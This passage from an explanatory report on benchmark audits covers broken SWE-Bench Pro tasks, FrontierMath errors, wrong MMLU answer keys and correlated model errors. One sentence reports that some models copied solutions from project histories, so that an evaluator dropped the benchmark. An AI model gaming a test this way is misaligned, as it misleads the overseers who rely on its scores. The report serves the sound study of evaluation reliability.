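If 3% of the 800 passes were wrong, there would be 24 silent failures. If all 200 rejections were correct, the checker would have caught 200 of 224 wrong outputs, so a clean audit of 100 passes can't rule out a specificity as low as 89%.

### Broken tests and wrong keys in well-known benchmarks

An answer key or a set of tests can also be wrong, in which case a checker that applies it perfectly still gives wrong verdicts. Three recent audits of this kind selected their material in different ways:

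| Benchmark | How the audit chose what to review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | An automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks | 200 tasks broken by one review, 249 by another |
| FrontierMath | An AI-assisted review of the benchmark, then a human one | Errors in 42% of problems |
| MMLU | 69 of 5,406 questions where 12 models all gave the same answer and the key differed | 63 wrong keys, 6 unresolved |

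*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro. A filter flagged tasks using the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. Agents that could run the code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found that 27.4% of tasks were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

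The other 445 tasks did not get this deeper review, so the true figure could be higher. The agents also did worst on the fault that lets silent failures through, which is tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best model had passed 80.3% of the benchmark's tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so the model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be good work that happened to satisfy a faulty test, but others may not be. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

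FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows that a random sample is not enough if reviewers miss errors. A second expert review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI later reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

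The corrected version came out in June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The corrected and removed problems made up 42% of the original set. If the error rate had already been 42% when the early estimate was made, a random sample of 20 problems should have contained about eight faulty ones, so chance can't explain the estimate of 1 in 20. The first reviewers probably missed most of the errors, although the set of problems had also changed and the later review may have counted smaller faults.

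### Can strong models find the wrong keys?

Strong models make suspicious answer keys much easier to find. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on MMLU questions and reviewed the 69 where all 12 agreed on an answer other than the key. Their December 2026 preprint is summarised in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The key was wrong in all 63 cases they could resolve, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them. For example, the keyed answer to one question was that importing a Chinese-made entertainment system lowers both US net exports and GDP, but the models correctly answered that GDP stays the same.

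A unanimous objection is therefore strong evidence that a key is wrong, but many wrong keys don't draw one. An earlier expert review had already corrected 85 of the keys, and all 12 models objected to only 34 of those (40%). If they also all object to 40% of the previously unknown wrong keys, the 63 confirmed errors imply about 158 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. This estimate is rough, since the errors that experts find may be easier for models to find too. The earlier review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions have some kind of error, but it also counted faults such as missing context.

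A search for disputed answer keys can't catch a wrong key that the models reproduce, either because they make the same mistake or because they saw the key in training. The checker passes these answers, and the search is another audit that examines only failures.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models were both marked wrong on a question about an image, they had chosen the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the questions to break any link. Some of those shared answers may have been right and the answer key wrong, so the 64–74% figure may overstate how often the models made the same mistake.

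Systems that share software also share the errors it causes. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) studied four systems that search company reports for financial limits in loan agreements. Where all four found nothing, other models read the full reports and found a limit in 16 of 220. The systems missed all 16 because of rules they had in common, such as which passages to select and which quotes to accept, and not because they received a clause and overlooked it. A fifth system with the same rules would not have helped.

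Models that check an answer key should answer independently, because conferring makes their agreement even less informative. In one test in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), consultation raised the share of unanimous answers to medical questions from 72.3% to 94.9%. But the accuracy of those unanimous answers fell from 79.8% to 72.7%, partly because the models now also agreed on harder questions.

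*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses a method that doesn't need unanimity. It flags questions for expert review when the pattern of right and wrong answers across models doesn't fit a single underlying ability. Faulty questions can affect rankings. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third lowest among the compared models before the benchmarks were revised and rose afterward.

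An audit should include some questions that look sound, whatever method is used to flag the suspect ones. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models solved and 20 that all 21 models solved. They removed two of the 40 and revised 19.

*From Small to Large* (2026) did something similar with medical questions, using Claude Opus 5.5 to judge 612 answer keys, including 60 picked at random from questions that all 12 models had answered correctly. Claude chose its own answer before judging each key, and it didn't see the models' answers or why the question had been included. A second reviewer then had to defend the published key, and a flag stood only if that defence failed. Removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the order of only two models, which had been tied.

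The second reviewer reduces false alarms but can't recover an error that the first one missed. Most of the flags also don't prove that the answer key is wrong. Among the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 flags stood, of which four were for wrong keys and two for outdated ones. The other 54 were for ambiguous questions or a second defensible answer, and a clinician has to decide those.
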